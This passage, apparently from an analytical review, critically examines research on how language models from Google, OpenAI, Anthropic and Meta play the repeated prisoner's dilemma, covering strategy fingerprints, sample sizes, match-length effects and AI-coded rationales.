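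Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of comparison in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They trained classifiers on artificial matches played by four strategies: constant cooperation, constant defection, Tit for Tat, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. The best classifier identified the strategy correctly about 94% of the time when 5% of moves were random errors. In matches between language models, it classified Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly as a constant cooperator (31.7%) or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (29.6%), and GPT-4o most often as Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (34.1%).

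Labels of this kind depend on the list of candidate strategies. Grim Trigger was not among the four, so the classifier could not assign it to any model, although it is the label closest to Gemini's and OpenAI's fingerprints. Huynh and colleagues also acknowledge that the record of a short match can fit several strategies. Ten rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation, for example, are equally consistent with constant cooperation, Tit for Tat, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Huynh and colleagues therefore also assigned every other strategy that matched the moves.

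### The missing opening move

Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat have the same fingerprint, (1, 0, 1, 0), and differ only in the first round. That difference determined which of them survived the 75% run.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) matched language models against 240 classic strategies and measured how often a player opened with C, a property called niceness. It also measured forgivingness, the share of the opponent's defections that a player answered with C. This measure combines CD and DD, as does *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that sorts moves only by what the co-player did in the previous round. The fingerprint separates CD from DD, since forgiving an unprovoked defection and breaking out of mutual defection are different decisions.

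The fingerprint omits the opening move, which matters for Gemini. In the advanced 10% run, Gemini played 20 matches against Grim Trigger and cooperated in 70% of its moves. Grim Trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have done so in some of these matches. A player that opened with C and then followed Gemini's fingerprint would have cooperated in about 95% of its moves against this opponent. For that rate to fall to 70%, the player would have had to open with D in more than a quarter of the matches.

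Gemini may have been unlucky, with a few rare defections falling early in long matches, and 20 matches are too few to rule this out. But the gap cannot come from Gemini recognising Grim Trigger and treating it differently, because until a player defects, Grim Trigger plays the same moves as Tit for Tat and every other strategy that never defects first. If Gemini did open with D fairly often, its fingerprint leaves out part of its ruthlessness.

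### Memory longer than one round

A fingerprint describes a memory-one strategy completely, apart from its opening move. The models in the 2025 tournaments could see up to 20 earlier moves, so they could respond differently to the same outcome depending on what had come before. An opponent's single defection after ten rounds of cooperation and its tenth defection in a row both count as CD if the model cooperated in that round. The fingerprint averages over these cases. Pal and colleagues make the same criticism, describing the four numbers as statistics about accumulated behaviour rather than as the strategies the models were following.

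Gradual, for example, punishes each new defection for longer than the last. Over a whole tournament, its cooperation rate after mutual defection (DD) would be a fraction between 0 and 1, as if it sometimes cooperated by chance, although it is deterministic.

A model's own choices also affect which situations are counted. A player reaches DC only by defecting against someone who cooperated, and it may have defected because earlier rounds made the opponent look exploitable. Against opponents that don't respond to its moves, such as Alternator and Random, a player maximises its score by continuing to defect. A low cooperation rate after DC can therefore come from correctly identifying such an opponent or from a general readiness to exploit.

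### Small numbers of cases

The values for CD, DC and DD are based on far fewer decisions than the value for CC. OpenAI's model in the 75% run is an extreme example. Its value after CD was 0.167 and it retaliated five times, so it faced this situation only six times. A 95% confidence interval for one cooperation in six decisions is 3% to 56%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report the corresponding counts for the 10% runs, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Gemini almost always answered exploitation with D and seldom returned to C, so frequent exploitation would have pushed its cooperation rate well below the reported 85.2%. If matches averaged ten rounds, opponents exploited Gemini in at most about 3% of its roughly 2,300 moves. The 0.034 would then represent about two cooperative moves in some 60 decisions, with a 95% interval from 1% to 12%.

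By the same reasoning, the OpenAI model's 0.155 is about 13 cooperative moves in 85 decisions, with an interval from 9% to 25%. The two models' intervals overlap slightly, and both are probably too narrow because decisions within a match are not independent. The difference between the models is still likely to be real, since Gemini had the lower value after CD in all five tournaments that used the newer models.

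Claude's figures are based on more moves, about 4,000. But it defected in only 4.2% of them, so its DC and DD values together come from about 150 decisions.

### The influence of the opponents

OpenAI's model cooperated after being exploited 15.5% of the time in the advanced run, 23.4% in the mutation run and 47.3% in the three-company tournament. All three used the same model, prompt and termination probability, and only the opponents differed. In the table of distances, the model's nearest classic strategy changes from Grim Trigger in the advanced run to Generous Tit for Tat in the mutation run.

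A player with a fixed rule can produce such a shift. Suppose a player forgives an opponent's first defection 60% of the time and never forgives a later one. If first defections make up 25% of the CD cases in a tournament, its rate of cooperation after CD is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and if they make up 80%, the rate is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These rates are close to the lowest and highest figures for OpenAI's model.

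The 24-player tournaments contained several strategies that defect repeatedly once a match has gone wrong, such as Grim Trigger and Prober. The three-company tournament had neither. Its main source of defections was Random, which is as likely to play C as D after defecting, so a model could easily mistake one of its defections for an isolated lapse.

Claude therefore probably showed most of its forgiveness against Random. Forgiving Random has no strategic benefit, since cooperating against it earns 1.5 points a move on average and defecting earns 3. Against opponents that defected in response to earlier moves, Claude's forgiveness score of 0.626 might be lower, or it might be higher if one forgiving move were usually enough to restore cooperation. We can't tell from this tournament, because Claude never played against the other classic strategies.

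Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the shifts differently. They write that Gemini learned to forgive the random defections in the mutation run, and that it cooperated more in the three-company tournament because it recognised that its opponents were not simple automatons. Gemini may well have responded to its opponents' moves within a match. But its average response can change even if the way it responds does not, and it could not learn across a tournament because it had no memory between matches.

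### Asking for the strategy directly

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem of varying opponents by testing models without any. They described the game to a model, stated what both players had done in the previous round, and asked for the next move. Asking this for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, and asking separately for the opening move, gives a complete memory-one strategy.

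Their baseline prompt describes an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds. It gives the two options the neutral names L and R, where L is the cooperative move, and does not use the words "cooperate", "defect" or "prisoner's dilemma". The payoffs are the same as in the 2025 tournaments, and the prompt states that the final reward is the total number of points. The model must answer with a single letter and no explanation.

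Pal and colleagues asked each model each of the five questions 50 times. For four of the models they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time. For GPT-5 they fixed the random seed and set the reasoning effort to high. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

| Model | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest classic strategy, according to Pal and colleagues |
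|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift (approximately) |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim Trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver (approximately) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit for Tat (approximately) |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o gave the same answer to each question every time, so their strategies match Forgiver and Grim Trigger exactly. The approximate labels are less certain. After mutual defection, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 42% of its answers. Grim Trigger never cooperates in that situation and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift always does, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is slightly closer to Grim Trigger. Pal and colleagues applied the Grim Trigger label to almost identical answers in another experiment. GPT-5 falls about halfway between Win-Stay, Lose-Shift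 and Forgiver, since it cooperated 27 times out of 50 after exploiting the other player.

They also report confidence intervals, such as 0% to 7% for an answer that never occurred in 50 trials. These intervals cover only the randomness in a model's answers to one prompt. Fifty repetitions of the same question at a temperature of zero are little evidence of how the model would answer a differently worded question.

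A model's complete strategy can be used to calculate how it would do against any opponent, including ones it never met. In an endless match, all five models' strategies are what Pal and colleagues call partners. A partner cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. In matches expected to last 100 rounds, only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama are still Nash equilibria.

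Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of tournaments among the five inferred strategies under 15 versions of the game. When each strategy also met a copy of itself, Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15. All five strategies cooperated readily in most versions, so these tournaments, like those of 2025, favoured cooperators.

Both methods found that models from the three companies nearly always keep up mutual cooperation, and that Claude was the readiest to cooperate after exploiting the other player. The main difference between the companies in the 2025 fingerprints was how they responded to being exploited, with Claude the most forgiving, then OpenAI's model, then Gemini. This difference disappears in the answers collected by Pal and colleagues, where Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all defected 50 times out of 50 after being exploited, and only Llama, made by Meta,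 sometimes cooperated.

### Why the two Claude results differ

Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6% of the time after being exploited, while Pal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 never did. After mutual defection, Claude 3 Haiku was the less lenient of the two, cooperating 39.7% of the time against 100% for Claude Sonnet 4. The name Forgiver obscures the first difference, because that strategy always retaliates at once and is lenient only afterwards.

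Neither the temperature setting nor the stated chance of the match ending explains the contrast. A temperature of zero exaggerates a model's preferences, so a 30% tendency to cooperate could appear as 0 out of 50, but a 62.6% tendency would move towards 50 out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers when Pal and colleagues included a 10% termination probability in the prompt.

The length of the visible history is a more plausible cause, and Pal and colleagues tested it to a small extent by describing the previous two rounds instead of one. Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed considerably. With one round visible, it always cooperated after exploiting the other player, but with two visible, it did so only if the other player had exploited it in the round before that, which would make its own defection a justified retaliation. After being exploited in the latest round, it defected in every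 trial, whatever had happened in the earlier round.

Other models changed their response to exploitation once they could see a second round. GPT-5 never cooperated after being exploited (CD) when it saw only that round, but cooperated 46 times out of 50 when it had exploited the other player in the round before that. Llama never cooperated after being exploited twice in a row, but otherwise cooperated in at least 38 of its 50 answers. A strategy measured with one round visible can therefore be a poor guide to how a model plays when it sees the whole match.

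Longer records can have larger effects. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in four games, with between 0 and 80 earlier rounds visible and a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They tested seven models with openly available weights. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of moves when it could see two rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80, although several other models cooperated steadily. When the researchers replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, cooperation largely recovered.

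Liu and colleagues also found that cooperation often fell less when the models did not have to write out their reasoning first. The models in the 2025 tournaments wrote a rationale before every move, whereas Pal and colleagues allowed no explanation. Longer histories and written reasoning both tended to reduce cooperation, so they would not explain why Claude 3 Haiku, which had both, forgave more than Claude Sonnet 4, which had neither. However, Liu and colleagues did not test any Claude model, so the effects could be the opposite for Claude.

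With people, the two methods seem to give similar results. *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites two earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which participants wrote down a strategy in advance. The mix of strategies they chose was similar to the mix researchers inferred from round-by-round play. In the 2026 experiment, participants played practice matches before choosing a strategy, while a model answering an isolated question has no such practice.

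Pal and colleagues could not make the same check for their models. The models played one another in matches described as lasting at least ten rounds, with the full history visible, but every model cooperated in every round. The outcomes CD, DC and DD never occurred, so the matches don't show whether the models would have followed the strategies they gave when asked.

The opponents may explain part of the gap, because Claude 3 Haiku was probably exploited mostly by Random. A model that sees a mixed record of cooperation and defection may be more willing to cooperate again than one that sees a single round in which it earned nothing. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 also defected in the two-round test when mutual cooperation came before the opponent's defection, the history in which a defection is easiest to treat as an isolated lapse.

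The contrast probably comes mainly from the difference between the models. Claude 3 Haiku is older and smaller than Claude Sonnet 4, so the two may play differently. The temperature, the termination probability and a second visible round do not explain the contrast. The evidence is indirect, because neither team tested the same Claude model with both methods.

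## What happens to the styles when matches get shorter

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the fingerprints as "persistent", yet they also credit Gemini with adapting as the termination probability rose. Both can be true, because a style can persist either as the same behaviour at every match length or as the same response to changes in match length. OpenAI's model behaved nearly the same at every length. Gemini went from mostly cooperating to almost never cooperating, so its style can have persisted only as a way of adapting.

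One tournament at each match length can show that Gemini's behaviour changed, but only repeated tests can show that Gemini models regularly change in this way. Without repeated tests, one could call any inconsistent model adaptable.

### Cooperation rates at three match lengths

The table gives the share of all moves that were cooperative.

| Model | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
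| Gemini, basic | 63.1% | 47.3% | not run |
| OpenAI, basic | 80.9% | 80.2% | not run |
| Gemini, advanced | 85.2% | 76.8% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI, advanced | 87.6% | 87.1% | 95.7% |

Claude has no row in the table because it played only at p = 10%, so the 2025 tournaments provide no evidence on whether its forgiving style persists in shorter matches.

Both Gemini models cooperated less at p = 25% than at p = 10%, while both OpenAI models' cooperation rates changed by at most one percentage point. Some of Gemini's decline is due to its opponents. At p = 10%, Random, Alternator, Prober and Suspicious Tit for Tat became rarer during the advanced run, whereas at p = 25% they made up 8 of each player's 23 opponents in every phase. A player that retaliates will cooperate less against them even if it responds to each situation as before.

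The population in the advanced 25% run never changed, so we can estimate the size of this effect. Suppose each model had opened with C and then followed its fingerprint from the 10% run, and that Bayesian cooperated with anyone who cooperated with it. Gemini would have cooperated in about 80% of its moves and OpenAI's model in about 83%. The actual figures were 76.8% and 87.1%. Most of Gemini's decline can therefore be explained without any change in how it responded, while OpenAI's model became slightly more willing to cooperate even though its overall rate held steady. Each model made only about 865 moves, so gaps of three or four points could be due to chance.

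The same calculation with the fingerprints from the 25% run gives cooperation rates of 77% for Gemini and 86% for OpenAI's model. Both are close to the actual rates, which suggests that the two models nearly always opened with C. Gemini's low cooperation rate against Grim Trigger at p = 10% had suggested that it might often open with D, but if it had done so in a quarter of its matches at p = 25%, its overall cooperation rate would have been about 60%.

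### How the fingerprints moved

| Model | p | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10% | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Gemini | 25% | 0.981 | 0.017 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Gemini | 75% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 0.995 | 0.185 | 0.559 | 0.160 |
| OpenAI | 75% | 1.000 | 0.167 | no cases | no cases |

Payne and Alloui-Cros write that Gemini became progressively more ruthless as matches got shorter. The big change came between 25% and 75%. Between 10% and 25% the evidence is slight, because Gemini cooperated a little less often after being exploited (CD) and after exploiting the other player (DC), but a little more often after mutual defection (DD).

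When the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%, the largest change in the OpenAI model's fingerprint was in how often it returned to cooperation after exploiting the other player, which went from 0.333 to 0.559. Payne and Alloui-Cros find this puzzling, since a shorter match leaves less time to benefit from a good reputation. The 0.559 is based on few decisions. The model defected about 112 times in the 25% run, and about a quarter of those defections would have been the last move of their match, which leaves about 84 decisions that followed either exploitation (DC) or mutual defection (DD). If half of them followed DC, the 95% interval for the 0.559 would be about 0.41 to 0.70. The earlier 0.333 is outside that range, so luck is probably not the whole explanation.

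The length of the match history may partly explain the change. At p = 10%, about 35% of matches last longer than ten rounds, and a model in a long match that has gone badly sees many past defections each time it decides. At p = 25%, only about 6% of matches last that long. A model that grows less willing to cooperate after DC as defections accumulate would have a higher average cooperation rate after DC in short matches, even if it ignored the termination probability.

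### Where cooperating was a mistake

At p = 25%, both Grim Trigger and Tit for Tat can still sustain cooperation. So OpenAI's model made no error by cooperating as much as it had at p = 10%, and Gemini did not, in theory, need to cooperate less.

Returning to cooperation after a defection could also still earn a player more points. Suppose a player has just defected against Tit for Tat, which will defect in the next round. If the player cooperates from then on, it earns 0 in that round and then 3 points a round from mutual cooperation. If it keeps defecting, it earns 1 point a round.

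| p | Return to cooperation | Keep defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 10 |
| 25% | 9 | 4 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.33 |

The advantage of returning to cooperation shrinks as p rises but remains large at 25%. Against Random or Alternator, however, the player should keep defecting, because neither responds to the player's moves. The OpenAI model's greater tendency to return to cooperation could help or hurt it, depending on the opponent.

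At p = 75%, opening with C against a player that also opens with C is a mistake whatever the opponent does later. Opening with C earns at most 4.67 points on average, even if the opponent responds by letting itself be exploited for the rest of the match. Defecting from the start earns at least 5.33.

Against a constant defector, cooperating on the first move also scores one point less than defecting. The prompt told the models to maximise their own total score, so by that standard OpenAI's model played badly at p = 75%.

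### How little the 75% fingerprints contain

Because fingerprints leave out opening moves, only about one decision in four counts towards them at p = 75%.

OpenAI's model had two copies in each of the first two phases and then died out. Each copy played 23 matches per phase, for a total of 92 appearances and about 123 moves, about 31 of them after the first round. Payne and Alloui-Cros report a higher total of 194 decisions, and write that the model never defected first and retaliated five times.

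The reported total of 194 decisions is probably wrong, because no whole number of defections out of 194 gives the reported cooperation rate of 95.7%. Five defections in 194 decisions would give 97.4%. Five in 116 would give 95.7%, and 116 is close to the 123 moves that the population table implies. The remaining data are consistent with the claim that the model was never the first to defect.

Payne and Alloui-Cros base that claim on the missing values after DC and DD, but the cooperation rate is better evidence because it counts every move. A defection leads to a decision after DC or DD only if the match continues. All five retaliations came in the last round of their matches, which would happen by chance about one time in four, and an opening defection in a one-round match would not show up in those values either.

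They also describe the model's strategy as collapsing into unconditional cooperation. But the model defected after five of the six times an opponent exploited it, about the same share as in the longer matches. Its higher cooperation rate doesn't require a change of behaviour either. A player that opened with C and followed the OpenAI model's fingerprint from p = 25% would have cooperated in about 94% of its moves during those two phases, because such short matches leave few chances to retaliate. OpenAI's model seems to have played nearly the same strategy at all three match lengths.

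Gemini's fingerprint of four zeros means it never cooperated after the first round, so its roughly 32 cooperative moves must all have been opening moves. It made about 1,080 appearances across the five phases, so it opened with C about 3% of the time. The zeros after CC and CD are based on only about eight decisions in total, because Gemini could reach those outcomes only by opening with C, and only a quarter of matches had a second round.

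The opening moves are much stronger evidence than the fingerprints. A model saw no history in the first round, so every match at this setting opened with the same prompt, which Gemini received about 1,080 times and OpenAI's model 92 times. Gemini defected about 97% of the time, while OpenAI's model always or almost always cooperated. This is the clearest difference between two companies' models in the 2025 tournaments, although it comes from a single wording of the prompt.

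### Newer models with a stated chance of ending

To test whether newer models respond to the termination probability, Pal and colleagues added one sentence to their neutral prompt stating the chance that the interaction would end after each round. They used chances of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and asked each question 50 times, as before.

Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at all four settings, with the same answers each time. Against Forgiver, a constant defector scores more than a cooperator even in long matches, and the gap widens as matches get shorter. At p = 1%, the defector's expected score is 301 points and the cooperator's is 300. At p = 50%, the expected scores are 7.3 and 6, a 22% advantage for the defector.

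Llama 3.3 also played Grim Trigger, or something very close to it, whatever the size of the probability. Mentioning a probability at all did change its play. Without the added sentence, Llama cooperated 49 times out of 50 after exploiting the other player, but with it, Llama never did, even at p = 1%. GPT-4o always opened with C and never cooperated after CD or DC, while its cooperation after mutual defection varied without a clear trend.

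Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as matches got shorter. The table compares their opening moves with how confident a player must be that its opponent plays Grim Trigger, rather than constant defection, for cooperating on the first move to be worthwhile. Pal and colleagues report different figures for Gemini's opening move in their raw counts and their estimated strategies, so the table shows both.

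| p | Chance of Grim Trigger needed to open with C | Gemini 2.5 Pro opens with C | GPT-5 cooperates after DC | GPT-5 cooperates after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 197 | 98% | 86% | 100% |
| 10% | 1 in 17 | 90% or 74% | 84% | 98% |
| 20% | 1 in 7 | 60% or 50% | 78% | 100% |
| 50% | certainty | 20% or 46% | 18% | 64% |

In both sets, Gemini opened with C less often as p rose, but the size of the drop differed. At p = 50%, Gemini also defected after mutual cooperation in 6 of 50 answers, which it had almost never done in longer matches. GPT-5 kept opening with C (49 times out of 50 at p = 50%) but repaired cooperation after a defection much less often.

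The decline in Gemini's opening cooperation is the best evidence that its way of adapting persists, because the decline also appears in a different model, with a different prompt and no opponents. The two models differ in detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash apparently cooperated on the first move nearly every time at p = 25%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 50% or 60% of its answers at p = 20%, where a 1-in-7 chance of meeting Grim Trigger is enough to justify cooperating.

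The newer results for OpenAI models agree only partly with the older ones. GPT-4o opened with C at every setting, as GPT-4o mini had done in the tournaments, but GPT-5 adjusted to shorter matches. Pal and colleagues point out that Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4, by contrast, defected in every round when the prompt mentioned even a very small termination probability.

Cooperation could still be sustained at all of these probabilities, since Grim Trigger is barely still an equilibrium at p = 50%. Pal and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the prompt stated that there would be no further interaction with the other agent. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then chose D in all 50 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose C in 8 of 50, and Llama chose C every time. So Claude and GPT-4o can tell a single round from a repeated game, but they don't adjust gradually as the chance of ending rises.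 They must switch somewhere between a 50% chance of ending and certainty. GPT-4o mini had still not switched at 75%.

### Other tests of short horizons

*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* reports later evolutionary tournaments with a larger field than those of 2025: 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 classic strategies and three learning algorithms. The tournaments varied in match length, temperature and what the models could remember, including whether they could keep track of individual opponents. Most of the language models kept cooperating at high rates even in matches so short that theory predicts universal defection. Only GPT-5-mini adapted its play to the match length.

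This result weakens the case that adapting is characteristic of Gemini models. Google's models also competed, but the only model that adapted came from OpenAI, whose model had failed to adapt in 2025. The result does fit the answers GPT-5 gave to Pal and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash's collapse at p = 75% may depend on the particular model or prompt, but evidently not every Google model responds to short matches that way.

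Experimenters can also remove the prospect of future rounds with the same partner by changing partners after every round, so that nobody can reward or punish an earlier move. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models this way over 100 rounds and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated in 56.1% of moves with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87%. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the changing partners were agents without memory, while the fixed partners could remember past rounds. Still, a model that understood the situation should have cooperated less with changing partners, and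 the largest fall was Gemma's, from 93% to 88%.

Testing whether models respond to uncertainty itself requires matches of the same expected length, some with a known end and some without. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses this design, which is modelled on experiments with people. The prompt gives either a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, or an exact length equal to the corresponding average of 1, 2 or 4 rounds. Pal and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the models shared some human rules of thumb but applied them more rigidly and were less sensitive to context.

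### When the last round is known

Pal and colleagues ran ten-round matches between five models that knew which round was last. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and it earned 32 points to 27 against each of the other four. When it played a copy of itself, both got 28 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. GPT-5 took the first step of backward induction but did not go on to defect in round nine. Its last-round defection gained points because the other four models never stopped cooperating. Each pairing was run only once.

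A model can cooperate less when it knows the number of rounds without reasoning backwards from the last one. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared a stated continuation probability with a known number of rounds. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens (the study's unit of cooperation). Unlike people's, its cooperation did not drop in the last round. The study concludes that the model associates a type of game with a level of cooperation and does not work through the rounds. Smaller models, and models without instruction training, behaved the same in both conditions.

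Larger models' cooperation can drop sharply at the end of a game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured cooperation in each round of ten-round games. The prompts gave the current round and the total number of rounds. The figures below cover the study's cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 |
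|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.3% and 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and then never in round ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero. Affonso compares this with a theory of reputation, in which a player cooperates early so that others will keep cooperating, then defects when they can no longer retaliate. In the last round, people in similar experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time, so the Claude models were far more cooperative than people, and the Gemini models were less cooperative.

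Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the models may not apply backward induction to such choices. The 57% figure is also hard to interpret alone, because it reflects both the last round and Claude's responses to opponents that had defected earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its prisoner's dilemma moves. If it had always cooperated through round nine and dropped to 57% only in round ten, its average would have been about 96%. Most of the decline must therefore have come before the last round, probably as retaliation, and the known ending may have had little effect on Claude.

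Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop, by contrast, can only be a response to the known ending. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such response in the matches run by Pal and colleagues, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro met only opponents that had cooperated in all nine earlier rounds, and its prompt allowed no explanation, whereas Affonso's models also played against frequent defectors and often wrote out their reasoning. If the model version is the main cause of the different results, how Gemini adapts to the end of a match changed between generations.

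## What the models' stated reasons show about their choices

The moves show that Gemini responded to shorter matches and that OpenAI's model did not, but not whether either model weighed the termination probability before choosing. To find out, Payne and Alloui-Cros examined the rationales, the short explanations that the AI models wrote before each of their 31,949 moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models reason about the time horizon and their opponents, and that this reasoning produces the moves.

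### How two AI models coded the rationales

Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random 10% sample of the rationales, about 3,200, and had two AI models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, code them. Each coder marked whether a rationale referred to the remaining rounds or the termination probability explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent. Both models had also played in the tournaments, so each coded some of its own rationales.

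| Code | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 84.0% | 35% | 0.75 |
| Opponent modelling | 86.6% | 66% | 0.60 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders agreed slightly more often about opponent modelling, but two coders who both usually answer "yes" will often agree by chance. The paper's methods section gives a single kappa of 0.79, which matches neither figure.

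The coders disagreed about opponent modelling because they applied different definitions. Gemini looked for an explicit guess about the opponent's type, such as that it was playing Tit for Tat, and found one in 73.0% of rationales. Claude accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated, and found it in 85.5%. The coders disagreed on 13.4% of cases, and the 12.5-point gap means that Claude marked "yes" and Gemini "no" in nearly all of them. Claude's definition is a weak test of strategic thought because Tit for Tat itself would meet it, though that rule only reacts to the opponent's last move and makes no guess about the opponent's type.

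The paper's appendix describes the published file as a hand-coded sample of more than 5,000 rationales, but this does not match the method described in the text. Payne and Alloui-Cros do not report comparing the AI coders with human readers.

The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe each player's character based on its rationales. It called Gemini a "calculating game theorist", OpenAI's model a "principled and stubborn cooperator" and Claude a "sophisticated diplomat", and compared them to Henry Kissinger, Woodrow Wilson and George H. W. Bush respectively. These descriptions may be biased, since Google makes both Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of the players.

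### Mentions of the time horizon

Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the horizon appeared in all of Claude's rationales, about 95% of Gemini's and about 76% of those from OpenAI's models. The reference was explicit in more than half of Gemini's rationales, compared with 31% of those from OpenAI's models.

The overall rates of 95%, 76% and 100% are probably too high. One coder found a mention of the horizon in 78.3% of all the sampled rationales and the other in 75.7%, and the three rates could average that little only if OpenAI's models had written almost the whole sample. The paper's breakdown by match length uses only the codes both coders agreed on. Its totals are lower, but Gemini still mentions the horizon more often, in 70% of rationales (1,175 of 1,678) compared with 58% for OpenAI's models (558 of 970).

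| Setting | Gemini mentions horizon | Gemini's cooperation, with / without mention | OpenAI mentions horizon | OpenAI's cooperation, with / without mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 696 of 1,077 (65%) | 87% / 85% | 380 of 652 (58%) | 93% / 87% |
| 25% | 120 of 218 (55%) | 63% / 82% | 55 of 129 (43%) | 82% / 78% |
| 75% | 146 of 148 (99%) | 1% / 0% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 100% / 100% |
| 10% with mutation | 213 of 235 (91%) | 93% / 14% | 120 of 179 (67%) | 89% / 73% |

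At p = 75%, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 rationales and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros infer that Gemini became fixated on time as matches got shorter while OpenAI's model lost interest in it. Ten rationales are too few to measure such a decline, since the 95% interval for 3 in 10 runs from 7% to 65%.

Part of Gemini's rise from 55% to 99% in the table comes from a change of model. The 10% and 25% rows contain about as many rationales as several tournaments combined would produce, so they evidently mix Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The mutation run and the 75% run used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mentioned the horizon 91% of the time at p = 10% and 99% at p = 75%, a much smaller rise.

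Gemini's cooperation varied with mentions of the horizon in the direction game theory would suggest. When it mentioned the horizon, it cooperated less often at p = 25% and much more often in the mutation run, where matches were longer. The difference in the mutation run depends on 22 rationales that didn't mention the horizon, 19 of which ended in defection. For OpenAI's models, mentioning the horizon went with more cooperation or made no difference.

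### Mentions of the opponent

Payne and Alloui-Cros found that both companies' models cooperated less when their rationales discussed the opponent. OpenAI's models cooperated in all 105 sampled cases where the rationale did not discuss the opponent. The researchers suggest that thinking about the opponent alerts a model to the danger of exploitation. Gemini's rationales usually did not discuss the opponent at p = 75%, which the researchers consider sensible because an opponent matters less when there is little time to interact.

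A simpler explanation is that a model has no history to discuss in the first round, and first-round moves make up a share of all moves roughly equal to the termination probability.

| Setting | Opening moves as a share of all moves | Gemini rationales without opponent modelling | OpenAI rationales without opponent modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17 of 215 (8%) | 27 of 243 (11%) |
| 25% | 25% | 13 of 70 (19%) | 44 of 314 (14%) |
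| 75% | 75% | 103 of 147 (70%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| 10% with mutation | 10% | 18 of 245 (7%) | 24 of 202 (12%) |

The shares are similar enough to suggest that many of the rationales without opponent modelling were written for opening moves. OpenAI's models nearly always cooperated on the first move, which would explain why they always cooperated when they gave such rationales. Gemini's pattern also fits, as it cooperated in 29 of the 30 cases without opponent modelling at p = 10% and 25%, and in none of the 103 at p = 75%.

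The sample sizes are doubtful. OpenAI's models made about 1,760 moves in the two 25% runs, so a 10% sample should contain about 176 of their rationales, but the breakdown by opponent modelling has 314 and the breakdown by horizon has 129.

The largest difference that Payne and Alloui-Cros report concerns retaliation. The counts below follow from their percentages and totals.

| Response to an opponent's defection | Rationale models the opponent | Rationale does not |
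|---|---|---|
| Gemini defects | 196 of 203 (96.6%) | 73 of 86 (84.9%) |
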